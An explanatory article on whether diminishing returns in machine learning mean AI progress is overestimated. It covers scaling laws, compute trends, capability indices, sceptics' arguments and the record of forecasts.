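# Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning and Whether Its Pace Is Overestimated

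## What diminishing returns and the rate of progress mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Its best-known products are large language models, which read and write text. The companies that build them have improved them largely by spending more on computing power, data and researchers, and each further gain has tended to cost more than the last. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each added unit of an input yields a smaller gain than the one before. Some observers conclude that the rapid progress of recent years was a one-off and that forecasts based on it overestimate the pace. Others reply that inputs have grown and methods have improved quickly enough to keep the pace steady, or even to raise it. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly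 because they use the same words for different things.

### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model would have given the correct tokens higher probabilities.

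The loss is the average error of those predictions. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of about 3.0, and a model that always gave it one in two would have a loss of about 0.7. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The part of the loss that comes from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss, or floor, and the rest is the reducible loss.

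Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. For training, a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which therefore took about 6 × 10^23 operations.

Developers can use compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) or inference. Pretraining is the oldest of these uses. In RL, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model according to how the attempts score. Inference means running the finished model, and it takes more compute when the model writes out longer reasoning before it answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes RL as training in better reasoning techniques and inference compute as time to think.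 Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) offers the comparison of an employer who can get better work by giving staff more years of training or more time for each task. A company pays for training once per model and for inference with every answer.

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that models need less compute to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pretraining.

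Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord used estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Together, these imply that effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year.

The multiplication is convenient but can mislead, because it treats the efficiency gain as the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the gain depends on scale. An earlier estimate put it at 22,000-fold over ten years, but it could be as little as 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations. Much of what looks like a general improvement in methods appears only at large scale, so algorithmic progress is harder to separate from growth in compute than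 the multiplication makes it look.

### The scaling law and a worked example

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as an input grows. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest about two million times the smallest, and found that loss followed smooth power laws in model size, data and compute. The usual form for compute, as in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is

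reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, A is a constant and α is an exponent that sets how fast the loss falls. The fitted values of α are small.

If α is 0.05, for example, returns on compute diminish severely. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which removes about 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains and takes ten times as much compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The marginal return on compute, αA × C^(−α−1), shrinks about elevenfold each time C grows tenfold.

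The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. With an exponent of −0.05, a fivefold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 5^−0.05, or about 0.92. The reducible loss therefore falls by about 8% of what remains each year, for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

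Suppose the reducible loss starts at 100 points with one unit of compute. In the first year, developers add four units and reduce the loss by 7.7 points, or 1.9 points per unit. In the fifth year, they add 2,500 units and reduce it by 5.6 points, or 0.002 per unit. The return on each added unit has dropped more than 800-fold in four years, even though the loss has fallen by the same 7.7 percent every year.

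Someone has to supply the fivefold growth. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, interprets diminishing returns as a rising demand for money, power and engineering, and argues that the field can meet it only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep doubling in efficiency. Ord concludes in the essay for Forethought that progress over time has been impressive even though progress per unit of resources has not. The worked example shows why both can be true, and how much the steady pace depends on growth in inputs, which could slow.

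The exponent of 0.05 is not arbitrary, but it should not be taken as a measurement of how fast reducible loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues obtained a compute exponent of 0.050 by fitting the total loss, with no floor subtracted. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

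L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and α and β are the exponents for model size and data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Lu gives the exponent for compute as αβ/(α+β) when developers divide compute optimally between model size and data. With the corrected values, this exponent is about 0.18.

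With an exponent of 0.18, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about fifty times the compute instead of a million. Yet the total loss still barely falls. For Chinchilla's size and data, the corrected formula gives a total of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible, so removing a third of the reducible part lowers the total by less than 3%. How poor the returns look therefore depends on the estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody observes directly.

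On six models from the Pythia family, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor also changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and makes the fit much worse. If there is a floor, a plot of total loss against compute should bend gently even on logarithmic axes. In the essay for Forethought, Ord noticed such a bend in the Chinchilla results and took it as a sign of scaling even worse than a power law. That is correct for total loss, but a power law plus a floor would produce the same bend, so the bend alone is not evidence that the power law is failing.

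### Three claims that sound alike

People who talk about diminishing returns in AI may mean any of three things. The first is that each further unit of compute buys less improvement than the last. Everyone in the dispute accepts this, and the scaling law is a precise statement of it. The second is that models improve less per year than they used to. The third is that investors, forecasters or the public believe progress is faster than it is. The second and third claims are disputed.

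None of these claims implies another. Returns can diminish without a slowdown, as in the worked example. A slowdown doesn't mean that people overestimated the pace, since they may have expected it, or expected worse. And people can overestimate a steady pace, for instance by mistaking an expensive demonstration for an ordinary product. The claims also require different evidence. Experiments at different scales can establish diminishing returns, but showing a slowdown requires measurements over time, and showing overestimation requires those measurements plus a record of what people believed.

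A November 2024 post on the economics blog Econlib mixes returns to data, the pace of progress in one particular year, and other people's forecasts. On returns to data, the economist Scott Sumner imagined a reader who had absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then read a hundred more, and doubted that the reader would end up knowing even twice as much. On pace, he cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had missed its performance targets and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. From these points he suggested, while acknowledging the limits of his knowledge of the field, that very general superintelligence might arrive more slowly than some of its proponents expect.

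Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered in the comments that developers had always known about the severe diminishing returns and had used the fitted power laws to design their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote. He found the rumours interesting because they hinted that results had fallen below what the power laws predicted. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-line note on his site, gives the phrase's real meaning as "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws".

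Asking whether returns match the scaling law's prediction is much more useful than asking whether they diminish, because either answer is possible. With an exponent of 0.05, the law predicts that ten times the compute will lower reducible loss by 11%. A run that does so matches the prediction, even if its users find the result dull. A fall of only 5% would be a notable shortfall.

Gwern also listed several things that might have gone wrong at the companies, and on Econlib he stressed that they had very different implications. A training run might have failed for technical reasons. The model might have trained normally but predicted text less well than the scaling law implied. It might have had only ten times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, when earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, in which case only a modest gain was to be expected.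 The loss might have fallen as predicted while scores on harder tests did not improve, or the scores might have risen without impressing users. Only a shortfall in the loss would count against the scaling law. The last two possibilities would leave the law intact but raise doubts about how useful a lower loss is, and extrapolating the loss cannot resolve those doubts.

### One history on several axes

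Loss does not directly measure anything a user would notice, so most arguments about the pace of progress rely on other measures, two of which matter most.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. Doing well on harder tests raises a model's score more. The index has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150.

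A model's time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that the time horizon measures their difficulty, not how long a model can work on its own.

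These measures can make the same progress look very different. The table below follows an imaginary frontier that advances at constant rates. Compute grows fivefold a year and α is 0.05, as before. The ECI rises by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, appeared. Task length doubles with every 5 points of ECI, a rough correspondence Epoch AI observed when it launched the index. The starting length of ten minutes and the benchmark are invented, and real loss and real ECI might not move together in this way.

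| Year | Training compute | Reducible loss | ECI points gained | Score on one benchmark | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.4% | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 5 | 92 | 14 | 6% | 70 minutes |
| 2 | 25 | 85 | 28 | 50% | 8 hours |
| 3 | 125 | 79 | 42 | 94% | 56 hours |
| 4 | 625 | 72 | 56 | 99.6% | 390 hours |

On ordinary axes, reducible loss drops briefly as compute increases and then runs almost flat, which makes the technology look stalled. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the flat stretch becomes a steady downward slope. The ECI column makes a straight line against time. Task length grows at a steady rate of about sevenfold a year, so it also makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A reader who sees only the task length column might wrongly suppose that something dramatic happened in year 3.

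The benchmark column follows yet another pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, models a percentage score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the test's difficulty. While the test is far too hard, large improvements leave the score near zero. The score then rises quickly and levels off near 100%, even if the model keeps improving. In this column, the score rises by 44 points from year 2 to year 3 and by less than six from year 3 to year 4. A critic would call the smaller gain a slowdown, though an enthusiast who stopped watching at year 3 would have reported a breakthrough.

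A logarithmic axis can mislead readers, and how it does so depends on which axis is logarithmic. Ord's essay on the log-x chart, written for Forethought, discusses the chart OpenAI used to introduce o1, its first reasoning model. On it, accuracy on competition mathematics rose in a nearly straight line, but the horizontal axis was the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. When the vertical axis is logarithmic, as in the familiar charts of transistor counts, a straight line means exponential growth in the output, which a casual reader will tend to underrate.

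How severe diminishing returns look depends partly on the units used to measure progress. In Ord's essay on the scaling paradox, cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute, and he describes this as halving the model's inaccuracy. But loss is logarithmic. A loss of 6 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in 400, and a loss of 3 to about one in 20, so the same change is also a twentyfold improvement in probability. Neither description measures how useful the better predictions are. Ord acknowledges that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures do.

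No single measure of progress suits every purpose. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. Task length is relevant to how long a project a company can give a model, although METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Loss plotted against compute is more relevant to how much compute the next improvement will take. Any claim that progress is "slowing" or "exponential" needs to name the measure, because changing the scale can turn a gentle slowdown into a gentle acceleration.

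A sudden change of slope is harder to produce by rescaling the vertical axis, because a sharp bend in a trend stays at the same date under any smooth rescaling, provided that the measure has not reached a ceiling. Epoch AI gives a rate of 14 ECI points a year for the frontier since September 2024, against 6 a year for models without the new kind of reasoning. ECI points mean nothing on their own, but the ratio between the two rates is meaningful, and a rival account of the period has to explain it.

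## The case that progress is overestimated

People who think the pace of AI is overestimated seldom deny that models have improved. They object to extrapolating from the improvement, because they believe much of it came from sources that nobody can tap twice. Several writers have contributed to the argument, which has four premises:

1. Recent gains used up a stock of cheap compute and old ideas.
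2. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder.
3. Each new approach to scaling buys some time and then costs more.
4. Impressive demonstrations hide slow progress in fundamentals.

If all of this is true, the next few years should disappoint anyone who extends the trend of the last few.

### Beginner's gains

In 2022 a first-year doctoral student in machine learning systems compared the field to a novice weightlifter. Novices make rapid "noob gains", partly because they are learning the form that lets them use their big muscles, and the student thought AI had just done the same. In this analogy, the big muscle was the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, which runs efficiently on graphics chips (GPUs). Good form was pipeline parallelism, a way of splitting a large model across many chips. The student also included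 self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from raw data, for example by predicting hidden words, so nobody has to be paid to label examples.

The student wrote that all of these advances dated from 2018 or earlier, although self-supervised learning caught on for images only in 2020. Systems that predicted protein structures, drew pictures and played StarCraft had impressed the public since then, but they were all built around a large transformer, so on this view they used the same approach at a larger scale.

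The gains from cheaper hardware had also run out. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom by winning an image recognition contest in 2012, used a 25-year-old design, but over those 25 years chips had become perhaps a million times better at running it. The student did not expect another improvement that large. The largest training runs already cost about $10 million, nobody was yet willing to spend billions on one, and models could not grow a thousandfold again as they had in the previous four years.

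Gwern, who held the opposite view, restated the argument in the comments, and the student called the summary "spot on". In Gwern's version, the field had used up a compute overhang, meaning computing power that had been affordable for some time before anyone used it. Relatively small innovations such as the transformer had made it possible to use that power, and the rest of the progress had come from spending more money. PaLM, Google's large language model of 2022, was about as large as models would get for the foreseeable future. Progress would again be limited by research ideas, which would arrive unpredictably. This version is easier to test than the original because it makes more claims.

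An engineer who left the field in 2022, after three years of building tools that automate machine learning, had a similar impression. The engineer thought that the major modern techniques could be seen as slight reworkings of ideas 20 to 50 years old, and that many papers took an existing architecture, changed a few settings and ran it on a few datasets. The engineer also thought that the past decade's progress would not be repeated, because it depended on the discovery that learning algorithms run well on GPUs and that manufacturers can design GPUs for them. The engineer expected evaluation to be the next obstacle. Nobody could score translation or driving objectively enough to detect all but the largest improvements, so researchers would struggle to find out what worked. Even so, the engineer was unsure whether the sceptical view was right, and had become more impressed by what the technology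 could do.

### Methods that peak

Brian Chau made a more technical case in 2023, in the first part of a series on diminishing returns in machine learning. He argued that the methods behind the field's pace would together follow an S-shaped curve, and that most had stagnated or probably would within ten years. That part covers hardware. GPUs replaced general-purpose processors. Nvidia released its CUDA toolkit for programming them in 2007 and a library for neural networks in 2014, and Google introduced its own machine learning chips in 2016.

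Much of the gain came from removing waste. Chau compares this to a nuclear power plant whose entire output runs a giant flashlight, which shines on solar panels that supply the public. Removing the flashlight produces a large gain, but engineers can do it only once. Similarly, hand-written GPU instructions are far faster than automatically generated ones, but a brilliant engineer's version is only slightly faster than a junior engineer's. Optimisation also makes the field conservative, because a new kind of operation starts without the tuned code that established ones have, so researchers tend to vary what already runs fast.

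Chau also quoted an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that training a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million and one with ten trillion about $30 billion. A model ten times larger costs a hundred times more because developers normally train it on about ten times as much text. Chau concluded that AI progress was "slowing down or close to slowing down". He put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 below 5%, with AGI meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost. He acknowledged that the hardware data was far from complete, and the studies he compared used different models and tasks. His case therefore depends more on his explanation of why progress would slow than on any measured slowdown.

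### From model size to reasoning

By late 2024 the argument had moved to pretraining. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4-class models, which had already used most of the readily available data. They still thought it was too early to conclude that scaling was over. Like Gwern, they said technical problems might have delayed the larger models, and nobody outside the companies knew whether new sources of data, such as YouTube videos, would help.

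They saw plenty of easy gains in inference compute and expected rapid progress in the short term. But they expected large gains only in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, and small ones in writing or translation. They also doubted that the gains would go very far. In their own experiments on coding tasks, a model produced solutions until an automatic checker accepted one. When the checker was slightly unreliable, performance often peaked after about ten attempts and then fell. They wrote that it remained to be seen whether generating millions of tokens would help with any real problem. They recalled that RL had raised similar hopes a decade earlier by mastering Atari games, but had then failed to generalise much beyond them.

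Narayanan and colleagues were much less convinced than Chau that progress would slow, and called it "impossible to predict" whether it would. They were more confident that people overestimate how quickly better models change the economy. For comparison, the technology of the web had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but developers took another decade or two to realise the potential of web applications.

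The most recent case that scaling is reaching its limits comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. The first of the panel's twelve conclusions is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running into limits of data and compute, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel found that new high-quality data is running short and that compute for frontier models costs too much (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase. Sara Hooker, a member of the panel, had made a similar argument in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*,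 that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss and not performance on actual tasks.

The panel ends, however, by concluding that the pace since 2021 has been unprecedented and that few people predicted it. If the pace holds, the panel expects the next five years to be just as surprising. It therefore accepts most of the premises about scaling but not that progress as a whole is slowing, and its remark that few people predicted the pace suggests that most underestimated it.

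### The record of slowdown predictions

"Deep learning's diminishing returns", an IEEE Spectrum article discussed by researchers writing for AIhub (2021), warned that further cuts in error rates would need so much computing power that they would become financially and environmentally unsustainable. Costs did rise steeply, but companies kept paying them.

Companies' willingness to pay also proved the 2022 predictions about compute wrong. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year since 2020 implies an increase of about 600-fold over four years. Gwern's restatement was partly right, because the earlier trend had broken. In 2018 OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. But growth continued at the slower rate, and developers found uses for compute besides larger models, including more training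 text, RL and longer answers.

The student's statement that nobody was willing to spend billions on a training run "yet" described 2022, but the forecast needed it to stay true for some years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025. Much of that money pays for serving users, so the figure does not show what any single run cost, but it does show how much budgets had grown. One commenter had suggested in 2022 that, because human labour is expensive, useful models could earn enough to attract investment in larger ones.

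The student also expected less growth in the most studied areas. Language models were among these areas, yet they improved quickly. TIME reported that in June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions in a test designed to defeat web searches. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 outscored human experts. That result also counts against Chau's advice that economic forecasts should assume capabilities close to those of 2023. His prediction about AGI runs to 2043, so it remains open. An early commenter on his article had argued that AI progress would soon slow, and admitted having "lost a lot of Bayes points", an informal measure of forecasting success, to people who expected faster progress.

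More predictions of a slowdown followed the November 2024 reports of trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Japan Times (2024) described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that breakthroughs from large models might be slowing. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had been warning of a wall since 2022, thought the field had hit it. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, which improved on o1's science scores. The next day, according to *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, four leading American news outlets ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down.

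The November reports may well have been accurate about pretraining. But the gains of o1 and o3 came largely from RL and longer reasoning, and a disappointing pretraining run is weak evidence about those. *Scaling realities*, a response to the reports, made this distinction. It argued that scaling still worked but that products such as ChatGPT might not need a bigger model, and that nobody was suggesting o1's approach would reach its limit within a year or two. The forecast failed because people inferred slower overall progress from disappointing pretraining runs.

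Even the claim about pretraining is disputed. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited improvements in both pretraining and later training. According to the investor Tunguz, Vinyals said that the gain over the previous version was as big as any Google had seen and that there was no sign of a limit. Vinyals was praising his own company's product, so Narayanan and colleagues' warning about insiders' commercial interests applies to him too.

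The computer scientist Cal Newport took the lukewarm response to GPT-5 in August 2025 as a reason to lower expectations. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he advised readers to turn their attention away from technology leaders' "increasingly hyperbolic claims". He allowed that the tools could be useful, especially for programming, "though maybe not as much as some thought".

GPT-5 disappointed critics partly because they compared it with rivals a few months old rather than with GPT-4, which had come out almost two and a half years earlier. Frequent releases make each step look small. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out 14 months before. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, that gap equals four doublings of task length.

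Later events did not support the claim of a plateau either. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year covers the periods before and after GPT-5, and the AI100 panel counted software development and mathematics among the fields that AI was already transforming. Later progress does not refute Newport's separate observation that the tools of 2025 were far from outperforming people at almost all intellectual tasks.

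### What survived the failed forecasts

The premise about old ideas has held up better than the forecasts based on it. In the study that traced most gains in pretraining efficiency to scale, researchers at MIT FutureTech found that the other innovations they tested added less than tenfold in total, under a tenth of the overall improvement. Reasoning models also rely on old ideas, since they combine a language model with RL, which was already established. The forecasters' mistake was to think that cheap compute had run out. How much compute developers can afford depends on their budgets as well as on chips, and budgets grew once investors expected more from the models.

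Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, at least within a single method, and Chau's flashlight is a good example. The writer Ramez Naam has made a related argument about designing more intelligent machines. But this doesn't tell us how many methods remain. Narayanan and colleagues and *Scaling realities* both argued that newer methods had plenty of easy gains left just as pretraining seemed to be faltering. A series of S-curves can add up to steady progress if new ones start often enough, and Chau conceded that growth in one area sometimes makes up for a slowdown in another. To conclude that progress would slow overall, he also had to assume that no new method would arrive in time, but reasoning models arrived the following year.

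The claim that each approach gets more expensive has the strongest support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that in every release period it examined, performance stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much inference compute. Ord's calculations for RL also support the claim. The failed forecasts were about the speed of progress, so their failure does not refute this claim about its cost. The same analysis found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget, so the plateau can rise from one generation to the next.

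Whether demonstrations hide slow progress in fundamentals depends on what counts as progress. When critics pressed the student, the student explained that the claim was about research innovations and agreed that applications would still have a large effect on the world. Under that definition, no improvement in what models can do would refute the claim, but the claim also cannot support a forecast about capabilities. The departing engineer's worry about evaluation has been more useful. It fits the early results for o1, which improved most in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and hardly at all in writing.

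One commenter in 2022 drew a more optimistic conclusion from the student's argument. If the recent results needed few new ideas, a single further advance might allow several more years of improvement. The scarcity of new ideas makes fundamental progress less likely in the near future, but it also suggests that impressive results require less of it. Reasoning models, which arrived two years later, look much like the kind of advance the commenter had in mind, because one change of method, based largely on known techniques, gave developers two new ways to use compute.

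The reply may not hold for future progress. Few ideas were enough for the tasks models have mastered, but the remaining tasks may need more. Other developers were also able to copy the step to reasoning models quickly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had an open competitor to o1 by December 2024. But an advance that depended on new kinds of chips or data would probably spread more slowly.

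## The case that progress is steady or speeding up

People who expect fast progress to continue can accept that returns diminish and that the gains from every method eventually level off, but they deny that progress per year must fall as a result. Their case has two versions, which people often confuse. In the first, inputs grow fast enough to offset the diminishing returns, so the pace stays steady. In the second, the pace is rising because new methods have started faster trends and AI now helps with the research.

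### How returns can diminish at a steady pace

The steady version depends on a short calculation. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points, b, to a capability index such as the ECI, and that effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. Then

points gained per year = b × log₁₀(g)

Each point takes more effective compute than the one before, but the yearly gain stays the same as long as b and g do. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, makes this assumption about the ECI in its model. The logarithm also reduces the effect of a slowdown. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the index gains b points a year. If growth drops to fivefold, the index still gains 0.7b a year, and it stops rising only when effective compute stops growing.

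Progress speeds up if b or g rises. A new method that earns more points from each tenfold increase raises b, which makes the line steeper but leaves it straight. AI that helps with research raises g, and because better AI should help more, g could keep rising and bend the line upwards. The evidence for the first kind of acceleration is stronger. On three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), reasoning models improved two to three times faster than other models. There are early signs of the second kind. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), AI agents produced theoretical results faster than the two researchers could review them. Someone can accept that progress sped up in 2024 without expecting it to keep speeding up.

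### Stacked S-curves

For b to hold steady, new methods have to replace old ones as the old ones stop improving. The stacked S-curve argument describes how this could happen. A new method improves slowly while researchers get it to work. It then improves quickly, because its faults are obvious and nobody has put much effort into it yet, and levels off as the easy fixes run out. If another method starts improving quickly before the first one levels off, the total keeps rising at about the same rate, and from a distance the separate curves look like one straight line.

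In the invented example below, each of three methods eventually adds 30 points to a capability index. The methods reach the middle of their curves in years 2, 4 and 6.

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Total | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.2 | |
| 2 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 45.0 | 25.9 |
| 6 | 29.5 | 26.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 | 25.9 |
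| 8 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 26.4 | 85.8 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 89.4 | 3.6 |

Method A adds little after year 4, yet the total rises as much in the next two years as in the previous two. Someone who saw only the totals up to year 6 would see no sign of the slowdown that follows. Progress slows because there is no fourth method. One with its midpoint in year 8 would have kept the next gain at about 26 points.

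In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) turned this idea into a formal model. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of its base capability and a factor for reasoning, each of which follows an S-curve. (Multiplying is the same as adding on a logarithmic scale.) They also prove that the product of k evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to k, until the first curve bends. Each curve that passes its midpoint lowers that rate by roughly one unit, so with three curves the rate falls from three to two, then to one, then to nearly zero. Progress from a fixed set of methods therefore slows in stages, long before the last method flattens, and steady exponential growth requires adding new methods.

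Ge and colleagues also fitted curves to METR's data on 15 leading models. A single S-curve fitted well, with its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in June 2025. Later data has ruled that curve out. An S-curve of this kind can at most double after its inflection. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives two hours as the longest time horizon in November 2025, shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, so the curve could hardly rise above four hours. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its wide uncertainty range was 5.3 hours.

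The two-part version has held up better. It puts the inflection point for base capability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still estimated that the ECI was growing by 15 points a year, but two months after the second inflection point is too soon for a fair test. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible.

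The example in the table also shows how the argument could fail. If new methods kept arriving every two years and each added 30 points, the pace would settle at 15 points a year. It would drop to 10 if they came every three years instead, or if each added only 20 points. A later method might add its full 30 points in mathematics and programming but almost nothing elsewhere, and an index built from those subjects would not show the problem. Or each point might cost so much that developers could not afford to keep improving at the old speed.

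There are some grounds for doubting that progress will stay steady or speed up. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* estimated that reinforcement learning (RL) is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than pretraining, and thought its early gains came quickly partly because it had started from almost nothing. The commenter also thought RL had turned out much less general than people had hoped. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander counts only two sharp bends in AI's long-run trends, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in time horizons. The smooth stretches may hide many smaller curves, but if those two bends are the only large ones, nobody can predict with much confidence when a third will come.

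### Forecasts that were too slow

In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, forecast scores on two hard benchmarks. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) describes the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, the superforecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, they expected a rise from 7% to about 13% and thought anything over 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

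The miss on MATH was partly due to luck, because the top score came from a single paper published one day before the deadline. Had the deadline been two days earlier, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have looked too optimistic. There is less doubt that the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. They had expected a score of 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, and a model came within two points of it three years early.

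Forecasters partly learned from this. Steinhardt's next predictions, for July 2023, were close to what happened. But surveys of machine learning researchers have a more mixed record. In 2016, researchers expected too much of robotics and game playing and too little of language and programming. They thought a model would be able to write simple sorting algorithms in Python in about 2026, but one could by 2021. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, they expected it to be years before AI could write a high school history essay.

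The forecasts that predicted the slowest growth were about spending. In a tournament in late 2022, both experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million. They argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million, that companies were cutting back and that data was running short. Other sceptics made similar arguments in 2022, and they too were wrong because developers' budgets grew. The experts had started with higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the group.

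Cotra has underestimated progress too. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was below 24 hours, but with ten months left she no longer believed her forecast, and by March she expected more than 100 hours. She had relied mainly on the trend since 2019, in which time horizons doubled about every seven months. In 2025 they doubled every three and a half months, and that rate would have given a forecast of 54 hours. Averaging over a long period makes forecasters slow to notice a new trend, although they will sometimes mistake a brief spurt for a trend if they use only the latest year.

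### The biological anchors model

Cotra also wrote the most influential forecast of the early 2020s. In her 2020 report, she estimated how much compute it would take to train AGI, using comparisons with biology such as the amount of calculation in a human brain. She then estimated when developers would have that much effective compute, with a median in the early 2050s. In a 2023 version that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, Tom Davidson moved the date to 2043.

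Alexander's retrospective draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of these forecasts with figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figure was 10.7-fold. The forecasts for spending and chip prices were nearly right. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra and Davidson put at 30% a year when it was about 200%.

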